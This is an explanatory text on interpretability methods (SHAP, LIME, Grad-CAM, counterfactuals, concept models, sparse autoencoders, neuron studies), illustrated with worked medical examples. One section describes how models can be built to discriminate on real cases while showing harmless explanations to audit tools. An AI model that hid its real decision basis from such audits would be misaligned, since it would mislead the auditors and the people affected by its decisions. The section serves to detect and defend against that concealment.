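Seeing a model's rule may not help people catch its mistakes, even when the rule is short and every input is familiar. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants used a model with two inputs and others used one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and half saw only the prediction. The models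 gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

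The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. They tested this on another 800 people, warning some of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

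The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and a physician may notice an odd blood result more readily than the participants noticed a third bathroom. Still, the remedies are easy enough to try on a ward. The physician could record a first impression before seeing the score, the screen could flag unusual combinations of findings, and the full points table could open with one click.

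## Explaining by inputs: feature contributions, heat maps and counterfactuals

If a readable model loses too much accuracy, the hospital needs a separate method to explain the complex one. The most common methods explain a prediction in terms of its inputs. Feature contributions and heat maps show which inputs mattered, and counterfactuals show how changing the inputs would change the output. None of them reveals the model's intermediate findings or its complete rule.

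### Shapley values

Suppose a complex sepsis model gives a 45% risk to a patient who has high lactate and is over 75. Running the model with one or both findings removed gives three more outputs:

| Findings entered | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| High lactate only | 20% |
| Age over 75 only | 15% |
| Both | 45% |

This patient's output is 35 points above the output for someone with neither finding. To divide up those points, a program adds the findings one at a time and records each rise. If lactate goes first, it adds 10 points, and age then adds 25. If age goes first, it adds 5, and lactate then adds 30. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the program averages each finding's two rises. Lactate gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and age gets (25 + 5) / 2 = 15.

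These averages are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a game among cooperating players.

The table shows that the model outputs 15% for a patient over 75 with normal lactate. A physician who doubts the lactate reading might subtract its 20 points from 45% and expect 25%. High lactate alone adds 10 points, age over 75 alone adds 5, and the combination adds another 20. The Shapley calculation gives each finding half of those 20 points, but removing either finding removes all 20. If the ward moves patients to closer observation above 20%, the subtraction leads to the wrong decision, whereas running the model once more with normal lactate gives the right answer.

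With more inputs, the program has to consider more orders. For a model with *M* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs through every set of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. A model with 20 inputs has more than half a million sets for each input, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

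Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a widely used method called SHAP. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the contributions add up to the gap between the output and the starting value, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger effect. These conditions are sensible for dividing up a prediction, but the physician who doubts the lactate reading doesn't need that.

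### Choosing the comparison patient

Most models need a value for every input, so a program that treats an input as unknown has to fill in a value. The example above used the values of a patient with neither finding. On a geriatric ward, it might make more sense to compare the patient with someone who is also over 75 but has normal lactate. The starting value is then 15%, lactate contributes 30 points, and age contributes 0.

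The model does use age, but the patient and the comparison patient are both over 75. In the new comparison, lactate is the only difference between the two patients, so its contribution equals the real drop in output.

SHAP usually averages over many comparison patients from past records. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods of this kind in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that all of them rely on such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Ten items won't fit on a ward screen, but a short label such as "compared with the average patient on this ward" will.

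Inputs that often occur together cause a further problem. Suppose a model uses only lactate and outputs 40% when lactate is high and 10% when it is normal. Half of the patients in the records have high lactate, and exactly the same patients have low blood pressure. The average output is 25%, which leaves 15 points to explain for a patient with both findings.

If the program fills in unknown lactate values without regard to blood pressure, lactate gets all 15 points. If it instead fills in the lactate values that usually accompany low blood pressure, the blood pressure alone is enough to give an expected output of 40%, so each finding gets 7.5 points. The physician would then see a bar for blood pressure even though the model never used it. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches give the same contributions only when the inputs are independent.

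The first approach is better for finding out what the model used, but it runs the model on patients who don't exist, such as someone with low blood pressure and normal lactate. The training records don't show what the output should be for such patients, so the model's output may be nonsense, and it still goes into the average.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which imitates a complex model near a single case. A program makes altered copies of the case and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the case's features to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation.

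The two-finding sepsis case has only four possible versions, so a simplified form of LIME is easy to work out. How much the distant versions count affects the result:

| Importance of each version (original = 1) | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|
| All versions count equally | 20 | 15 |
| One finding changed: 1/4; both changed: 1/16 | 26 | 21 |
| One finding changed: 1/9; both changed: 1/81 | 28 | 23 |

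As the neighborhood shrinks, the numbers approach 30 and 25, the actual drops in the output when each finding is removed alone. The numbers in the second row add up to 47, but the gap to be explained is only 35. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns clinicians about both properties and adds that a badly chosen neighborhood can capture noise instead of the model's behavior.

A real case has too many possible variations to test them all, so LIME tests a random sample and can give a different explanation each time it runs. Patel (2026) measured this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, with a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP.

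Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, leaving the model unchanged. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people. But for between 45% and 94% of them, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP contribution of age changed by more than it normally does between reruns. Some of that change is legitimate, because the model received a different age. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, which suggests that experts should rely more on the ranking than on the exact size of each contribution.

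### What contributions can't predict

In the lactate example, the contribution did not correctly indicate how far the output would fall. When an input is a measurement that can take many values, its contribution may not even indicate whether the output would rise or fall.

Suppose a patient's lactate is 4 mmol/L and a comparison patient's is 1, with everything else the same. If a model outputs 40% for the patient and 10% for the comparison, lactate contributes 30 percentage points. Two models could both give these outputs but respond differently to other lactate values. The first model's output might rise steadily from 1 to 4 and beyond, while the second's might peak at 50% when lactate is 3 and already be falling at 4. If a repeat test shows 4.5, the first model's output goes up and the second's goes down, even though lactate's contribution was the same in both.

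Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the comparison cases.
- If the model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own curve.

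SHAP meets both, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. Suppose someone uses the contribution to judge whether the output rises or falls as lactate increases near this patient's value. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly reporting a rise, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting a fall, each taken for the least favorable model. For any way of reading the contribution, the theorem states:

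specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So a reader who is guaranteed to detect at least 90% of rises can be guaranteed to detect at most 10% of falls. Someone who ignored the explanation and answered "rise" 90% of the time would do just as well.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by fixing how the model's output behaves for inputs close to the patient's, then changing it elsewhere until the contribution equals any number they choose. Two models that respond to lactate in opposite ways can therefore give it the same contribution.

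So a positive contribution doesn't mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and a contribution of zero doesn't mean that changing the input would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that made the second mistake by treating eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's result for patient survival.

The theorem doesn't apply to models that are weighted sums, for which contributions do reveal the response to a change, or to inputs with only two values, such as the findings in the first sepsis table. It also concerns the worst-case model, so networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested such networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which measure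 how the output responds to tiny changes, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

The remedy is to run the model again with the changed input. A single question about one patient takes one run. For a broader check of ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes too abruptly. A hospital could complete that many runs overnight for most models that use tabular data.

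Averaging contributions over many cases also leaves out a lot. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) applied SHAP to a model that predicts failures in Scania trucks. The most important inputs included time in service and two sensor readings labeled "397_31" and "459_19". Scania had anonymized the data, so its own engineers may know what these labels mean, but nobody else can use them to decide which part to inspect.

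The chart of important inputs also doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms. On the test data, the model put 3,052 trucks in the most urgent class, and only 51 of them belonged there. The researchers chose models by a score that penalizes a missed failure by up to 500 points and a false alarm by at most 10, which probably explains why there were so many false alarms. A fleet manager would need to know about that score before acting on any individual warning.

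### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A list of each pixel's contribution would mean little to a radiologist, so image tools usually show a heat map. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is one of the best-known methods. It works on convolutional networks, which detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. The last pattern-detecting layer produces a set of grids, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

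1. The program runs the image through the network and picks the class to explain, such as "pneumonia".
2. It calculates how much the score for that class would change if each value in each grid changed slightly.
3. It averages these results over each grid, which gives every pattern a single weight.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
5. It replaces negative totals with zero, enlarges the result and lays it over the image.

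In this small example there are two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4, and the grid has only four squares:

| Square | Pattern A | Pattern B | 0.5 × A − 0.4 × B | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |

Only the top right square is colored. The map shows where the evidence was but not what it was. Step 4 merged the patterns, so the radiologist can't tell that the color came from pattern A, and pattern A has no name in the network anyway. Step 5 also removed the squares that counted against pneumonia, which a radiologist might have wanted to see.

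Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their map highlights the cat in a photograph, but they say it remains unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat". They suggest combining the map with a finer method that brings out details such as stripes. The networks they used had grids of 14 by 14 squares. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each square would be 2.5 cm across, larger than many of the spots radiologists look for.

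Heat maps of heart tracings have the same ambiguity. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heat map that highlights the T wave, the bump after each heartbeat's main spike. The network may have responded to the wave's height, shape or timing, and a cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each. The paper places heat maps at the first of five levels of explanation, below methods that show how a change would affect the prediction and methods that name the feature.

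A highlight's location can still reveal a problem when it is obviously wrong, like the highlight outside the lung in the earlier cancer example. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, lists tissue folds and scanner artifacts as similar warning signs. A highlight on the tumor is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the network could be responding to something irrelevant in the same place, such as stain strength.

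### When methods disagree

Different heat-map methods may produce different maps for the same image. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared five methods on three networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. The first score in the table measures how well each map for the most accurate network matched the area pathologists had marked. It is the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area they cover. The second score comes from a deletion test, which a later section covers. It measures how far a network's output fell when the highlighted pixels were blanked out, averaged over the three networks.

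| Method | Match with pathologists | Effect of blanking out |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, averaged over three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME on a square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The method that best matched the pathologists was not the most faithful to the network, so a hospital that picks the most convincing map may pick the wrong one. Speed also matters because a slide can have 50,000 patches. GradCAM++ took 0.06 seconds per patch, while SHAP took 14.2.

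da Silva also measured how far the maps overlapped with each other. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, where 1 means identical maps. If two maps mark areas of equal size, a score of 0.71 means that 29% of each lies outside the other. da Silva takes the higher scores as a sign that the methods had found the regions that really mattered, and suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods agree on.

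That suggestion needs more evidence. Two maps that each marked a random half of the patch would score about 0.50 by chance, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much each map covered. The comparison with pathologists also left out every patch the network had misclassified, and those are the patches where a pathologist most needs a warning.

Agreement was lower on heart tracings. Arends and colleagues applied 12 methods to 90 networks trained on records from 191,757 patients. Closely related methods sometimes gave nearly identical maps, with a correlation as high as 0.96, but maps from different families of methods had little in common.

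They also trained the same kind of network ten times for each diagnosis, changing only the random starting values. All the networks were accurate, but for most methods the average correlation between the maps from different training runs was only 0.41 to 0.65. Equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the tracing, so the methods aren't necessarily at fault. For a hospital, this means a routine software update could change the heat maps without changing the diagnoses.

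Inspecting heat maps does not show which one is right. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes brain tumor research in which several methods related to Grad-CAM produced believable maps that often differed in which regions they marked as important. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites earlier research in which all seven methods tested on chest X-rays located abnormalities significantly worse than radiologists did. Those maps may still be faithful to the network, because it may have been using something other than the abnormality.

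Explanation methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. In the sepsis case, lactate got 20 points from the Shapley calculation, 26 from one version of LIME and 30 from rerunning the model without it, and all three numbers are correct. The team should therefore find out what the expert wants to know before comparing methods. If it is considering a heat map, it should also check whether one helps the expert. In one trial with 35 neurosurgeons, which the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias, adding heat maps to the prediction barely improved the surgeons' accuracy.

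### Searching for a counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a different result next time. To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the smallest change to the real case that would change the decision. The program needs only the model's outputs, and anyone with access to the model can check the result by running the changed case.

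"Closest" needs a definition, however. Suppose a patient has a lactate of 3.5 mmol/L, takes 26 breaths a minute and gets an output of 34%. The hospital starts treatment above 30%. Near this patient, the output falls by 4 points for each 1 mmol/L less lactate and by 1 point for each breath less. The program counts a change of 1 mmol/L or 4 breaths as one step, because those are typical differences between patients. Three changes would each bring the output down to 30%:

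| Changed case | Steps added up | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate 2.5, 26 breaths | 1 | 1 |
| Lactate 3.5, 22 breaths | 1 | 1 |
| Lactate 3.0, 24 breaths | 1 | 0.71 |

If the program measures distance by adding up the steps, all three counterfactuals are equally close, as are countless mixtures in between. If it uses straight-line distance, the third is closest. If it minimizes the number of inputs changed, the first two tie. The physician sees only one counterfactual and might conclude that the prediction depended on lactate, or on breathing, depending on which one is shown.

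This freedom also lets an organization choose the explanation that suits it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) traces the problem to the many ways of defining a minimal change. The bank in the earlier loan example could truthfully talk about the applicant's debts and never mention the postcode. Asking for every relevant counterfactual quickly becomes impractical. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs the decision might have used improperly. Three suspect inputs give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

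Some of the closest cases are impossible. An 80-year-old patient can't become 70, and a jet engine can't produce the same thrust on half the fuel. Developers therefore add restrictions. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), the usual ones are to change few inputs, leave fixed characteristics alone and stay close to cases that occur in the data. But the only property with an agreed measure is whether the decision changes.

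Restrictions on counterfactuals that help one reader can mislead another. A program that advises loan applicants shouldn't suggest changing their age, but a lawyer looking for age discrimination needs a counterfactual that changes only the applicant's age. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "fairness" among the properties researchers have proposed, meaning that the counterfactual doesn't mention protected characteristics. A bank that applied this rule to every explanation would remove the counterfactuals that could show it was discriminating.

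A possible change to an input may also change the model's output without changing the real outcome. Paracetamol can bring a fever below 38 °C, which would lower the sepsis model's output, but the patient would still have the infection. Some researchers require counterfactuals to follow known causal relationships, so that changing one input also changes whatever depends on it. This requires a causal account of the disease or the machine, which the prediction model doesn't provide.

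### Explanations that hide a biased model

A dishonest developer can also control the explanations, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). They built models that made decisions about real people based only on race or gender, but the LIME and SHAP explanations suggested that the models relied on harmless inputs.

This is possible because both methods test the model on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. A model can discriminate against real applicants and still produce unbiased predictions for the artificial cases.

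Later research has improved detection without removing the risk. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the original experiments and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP exposed the bias much better than either method alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a measure of explanation quality that consistently scored the correct explanation above the disguised ones, which an older measure often failed to do. However, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that concealment remains possible as long as auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model, even if its predictions are public.

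An auditor should therefore start with the model's decisions on real applicants, because bias affects applicants only through those decisions. If the model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another with similar incomes and debts, the bank has to account for the difference, whatever the explanations show. The auditor also needs proof that the model being inspected is the one the bank uses.

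## Explaining by similar cases and by concepts

A heat map can show a dermatologist which part of a mole influenced a prediction, but not whether the network responded to the border, the color or a hair lying across the skin. Dermatologists talk about findings such as "irregular border" and compare a mole with others they have seen. Developers can explain predictions in similar ways by retrieving past cases that the network treats as similar, or by building a network that predicts named findings before giving a diagnosis. If the network already exists, researchers can search inside it for quantities that correspond to findings an expert would recognize.

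### Finding similar cases

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, recalculates the list layer by layer, and works out its prediction from the last list. A retrieval program saves this last list for every past case with a known diagnosis. When a new patient arrives, the program shows the past cases whose lists are closest to the new patient's.

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a network predicts that a mole with the list (6, 4) is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The archive holds five past moles:

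| Past mole | List | Distance from the new mole | Biopsy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 4) | 1.0 | Melanoma |
| B | (6, 6) | 2.0 | Harmless |
| C | (8, 6) | 2.8 | Harmless |
| D | (9, 4) | 3.0 | Melanoma |
| E | (10, 7) | 5.0 | Melanoma |

Two of the three closest moles, A, B and C, were harmless, so the dermatologist has a reason to doubt the prediction. But if the program retrieves only cases that share the predicted label, it shows A, D and E, all melanomas, and they all seem to support the prediction. Any archive with at least three melanomas would allow the program to show three, whether the prediction was right or wrong. A fairer display would show the closest cases whatever their diagnosis, or the closest of each kind with their distances. Here the closest melanoma is at a distance of 1.0 and the closest harmless mole is at 2.0.

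The share of melanomas among the neighbors also depends on what is in the archive, so it isn't the patient's risk. Suppose half the archived moles are melanomas, and so are 6 of the 10 most similar to a new mole. The odds among these neighbors are 6 to 4, or 1.5. If only 1 in 50 moles at the dermatologist's own clinic is a melanoma, the odds that the new mole is one are 49 times lower, about 0.03, which is a risk of about 3%.

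Similar cases give the dermatologist something to check. A biopsy result is a fact about a real patient, and the dermatologist can compare the two moles without trusting the network. But the program doesn't show why the network treats them as similar. The reason may be that both photographs include a ruler or come from the same camera. Retrieved moles that look nothing like the new one are a warning sign. The clinic can test this sign on past cases, just as a hospital can with heat maps that fall outside the lung.

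Similar cases can give an engineer a range of outcomes, which a single forecast lacks. If the five engines with the most similar sensor histories lasted another 22, 31, 34, 47 and 60 cycles, a planner who needs 15 cycles to arrange a replacement can see that even the shortest-lived engine would have left enough time. Lawyers already argue from similar cases, but they need cases with similar legally relevant facts, and two files can be matched because they use the same stock phrases. Lawyers also need the rulings that went against their client's position, since the other side will cite them, and retrieving only cases with the predicted result would leave those rulings out.

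### Predicting the findings first

A concept model has two stages. The first estimates a set of named findings from the image, and the second calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. To train it, the developer needs past images with a confirmed diagnosis and an expert's label for every finding. The training program adjusts the first stage to match the expert's labels and the second to match the diagnoses. Labeling takes an expert a long time, about 83 hours for six findings on 5,000 images at ten seconds per label.

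The second stage can be as simple as the points score in the section on readable models. In this invented example it starts from −4 and adds a weighted amount for each finding:

| Finding | Network's estimate | Weight | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 90% | 3 | 2.7 |
| Several colors | 70% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Blue-white veil (a hazy patch over the mole) | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |

The total is 0.4. As in the points score, this is the log-odds, and it converts to a 60% risk of melanoma. The dermatologist looks at the mole, sees that the border is regular, and changes the first estimate to 0%. The total falls to −2.3 and the risk to 9%.

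As with the sepsis model's infection estimate, the dermatologist can dispute each finding on its own. A separate test can also confirm or rule out some findings. If a chest X-ray model reports a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), a physician can check for it with ultrasound.

Correcting one estimate may not fix the whole prediction, however. If a hair made the border look irregular, it may also have raised the estimate for "several colors". That estimate stays at 70% until the dermatologist changes it too. The first stage still can't be read, so the dermatologist can't see what in the image led to the 90%.

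### Leakage

A concept model can use only the findings on its list. If the list leaves out something important, the model may learn to encode that information in its score for another finding, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose the only finding on the list is an irregular border, but an open sore on the mole also makes melanoma more likely. If the developer trains both stages together, the program can lower its overall error by making small changes to the border score whenever there is a sore. The second stage here calculates the log-odds as 6 × score − 3:

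| Border | Open sore | Border score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | No | 0.0 | 5% |
| Regular | Yes | 0.4 | 35% |
| Irregular | No | 0.6 | 65% |
| Irregular | Yes | 1.0 | 95% |

If any score above 0.5 counts as "irregular", the border score is right for all four kinds of mole, so an ordinary accuracy check would find no errors. But the second stage can now distinguish moles with a sore from those without, even though the screen doesn't show any information about sores.

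Leakage makes corrections dangerous. A dermatologist who sees a border score of 0.4 on a mole with a plainly regular border will reasonably change it to 0. The predicted risk then falls from 35% to 5%, because the border score also carried the evidence of the sore, and the correction erased it.

Training the stages separately no longer rewards the first stage for encoding the sore in the border score, but some leakage can remain. If one clinic has sicker patients and blurry photographs, the first stage may give those photographs middling scores, and the second stage can learn to associate middling scores with sicker patients.

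A developer can test for leakage by training a second stage on the experts' labels and comparing it with the one that uses the network's scores. The scores are estimates of those labels, so they shouldn't predict the diagnosis better than the labels do. If they do, they probably contain extra information. Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of that information, but also discards uncertainty about borderline findings. Adding the missing concept to the list, here "open sore", is better if the developer can identify it.

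### What studies with clinicians have found

The best recent overview of how clinicians respond to these methods is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which covers 51 studies found in searches up to November 2025. In several of these studies, explanations by similar cases and by concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions of the system and objective measures. Heat maps and other explanations based on inputs were more often associated with better opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

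That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The studies used different tasks and models, so a method may have looked better because its task was easier. The reviewers rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias, and they excluded 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Comparing methods within one trial is more informative. A later section covers a dermatology trial that compared explanations by similar cases with other formats.

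### Looking for features inside a finished network

Concept models need a list of findings before training. Most networks in use have no such list, so researchers have tried to find out afterward what their internal numbers represent. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a unit that produces one number, called its activation, for each input. Early results were discouraging because some neurons responded to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

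The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each one. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them:

1. Researchers run the original network on a large number of inputs and record the activations at one layer.
2. The autoencoder converts each list of activations into a longer list of features. For each feature, it multiplies the activations by a set of weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero.
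3. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features.
4. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many features active at once, so most features are zero for any one input.
5. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.
6. Researchers change the feature and check whether the original network's output changes as the name would suggest.

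Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 6 for a cat's face, and 3 and 0 for the front of a car. The first neuron's activation is the same for both images, so it can't be used to distinguish them. An autoencoder could learn a "cat" feature equal to half the second activation, and a "car" feature equal to the first activation minus half the second. The cat's face then has a "cat" value of 3 and a "car" value of 0, while the car has a "cat" value of 0 and a "car" value of 3.

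*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) applies a close relative of this method to GPT-2, an older language model. In the part of the model that determines which earlier words it attends to, only about 10 to 20 features were active for each token, few enough that an expert could read them all. But the autoencoder only approximates the original network, and a person or another model names the features, so a feature called "infection" may also respond to unrelated things.

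The names can be convincing even when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance results. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, heat maps and several other methods can likewise give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. A team that finds an "infection" feature should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If that search also finds convincing medical features, the original finding means little.

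### Are single neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

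That change is due partly to better tools and newer models, and partly to how a job is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He counts this as one job that grew, though someone who looked only at the finished neuron might count unrelated jobs. The estimate also depends on whether weak activations count, and Cammarata advises against treating it as precise.

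Working with Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

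Such a neuron may not explain much to a physician, though. A neuron that makes a model more likely to write "sepsis" has a clear effect, but the physician wants to know whether it was active because of an infected wound or because the word appeared in a template at the top of the record. Answering that requires tracing the neuron's inputs, and then the inputs to those. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these were related to the fact.

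Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict their behavior. Given a description, a second language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a real test of a description, but most neurons are rarely active in ordinary use, so even at that accuracy, most of the passages the model flags as activating a neuron can be wrong. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the model misclassifies 5% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. It correctly flags 95 passages and wrongly flags 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages activate the neuron.

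The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That still left 320 neurons in each layer for every token. At five seconds per description, reading about all of them would take 27 minutes for one layer and one token.

Larger models may make this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit and found that larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold. So a complete explanation of one prediction can be far too long to read, even if nearly every neuron is readable. Software could pick out the few neurons that mattered most, but the explanation would then be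 incomplete.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A network may also have learned something experts have no word for. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new chess concepts from it and teach them to some of the world's best players.

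*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) treats a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, meaning a particular weighted sum of them. To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and searched for a weighted sum that was consistently higher along the preferred line. They posed this search as a convex optimization problem, a kind for which a computer can reliably find the best solution.

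A search like this produces many meaningless directions, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also dropped concepts that human games already expressed well.

In the final test, four top grandmasters solved positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions of the same kind, and finally solved new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

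If the lessons had taught the players nothing, and each was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved 1 time in 16. The researchers also compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so practice with AlphaZero's unusual style of play could explain some of the improvement. Even so, the experiment is a rare case in which information from inside a network seems to have taught experts something. The researchers didn't need to name the concepts, because they could teach them through examples.

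Doctors would find it harder to learn this way. AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster, so its preferred move is a good substitute for the right answer. But a hospital's model may be wrong about the patients chosen to illustrate a concept, and doctors who studied those cases would learn its mistakes.

The concepts experts already use may also fit the best models poorly. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If that pattern holds in medicine, a search for familiar findings will work best in the layers furthest from the prediction.

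In biology, scientists can test a new quantity in a laboratory even if it has no name. In January 2026, Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by Wang and colleagues. A biomarker is a measurable sign of disease in the body, so other researchers can measure it in new patients without using the network. If the biomarker distinguishes people with Alzheimer's from people without the disease, the finding holds even if the explanation of how the network works was wrong.

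### Translating internal activity into words

The laboratories that did most to develop these methods no longer have complete explanation as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and the team now favors work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

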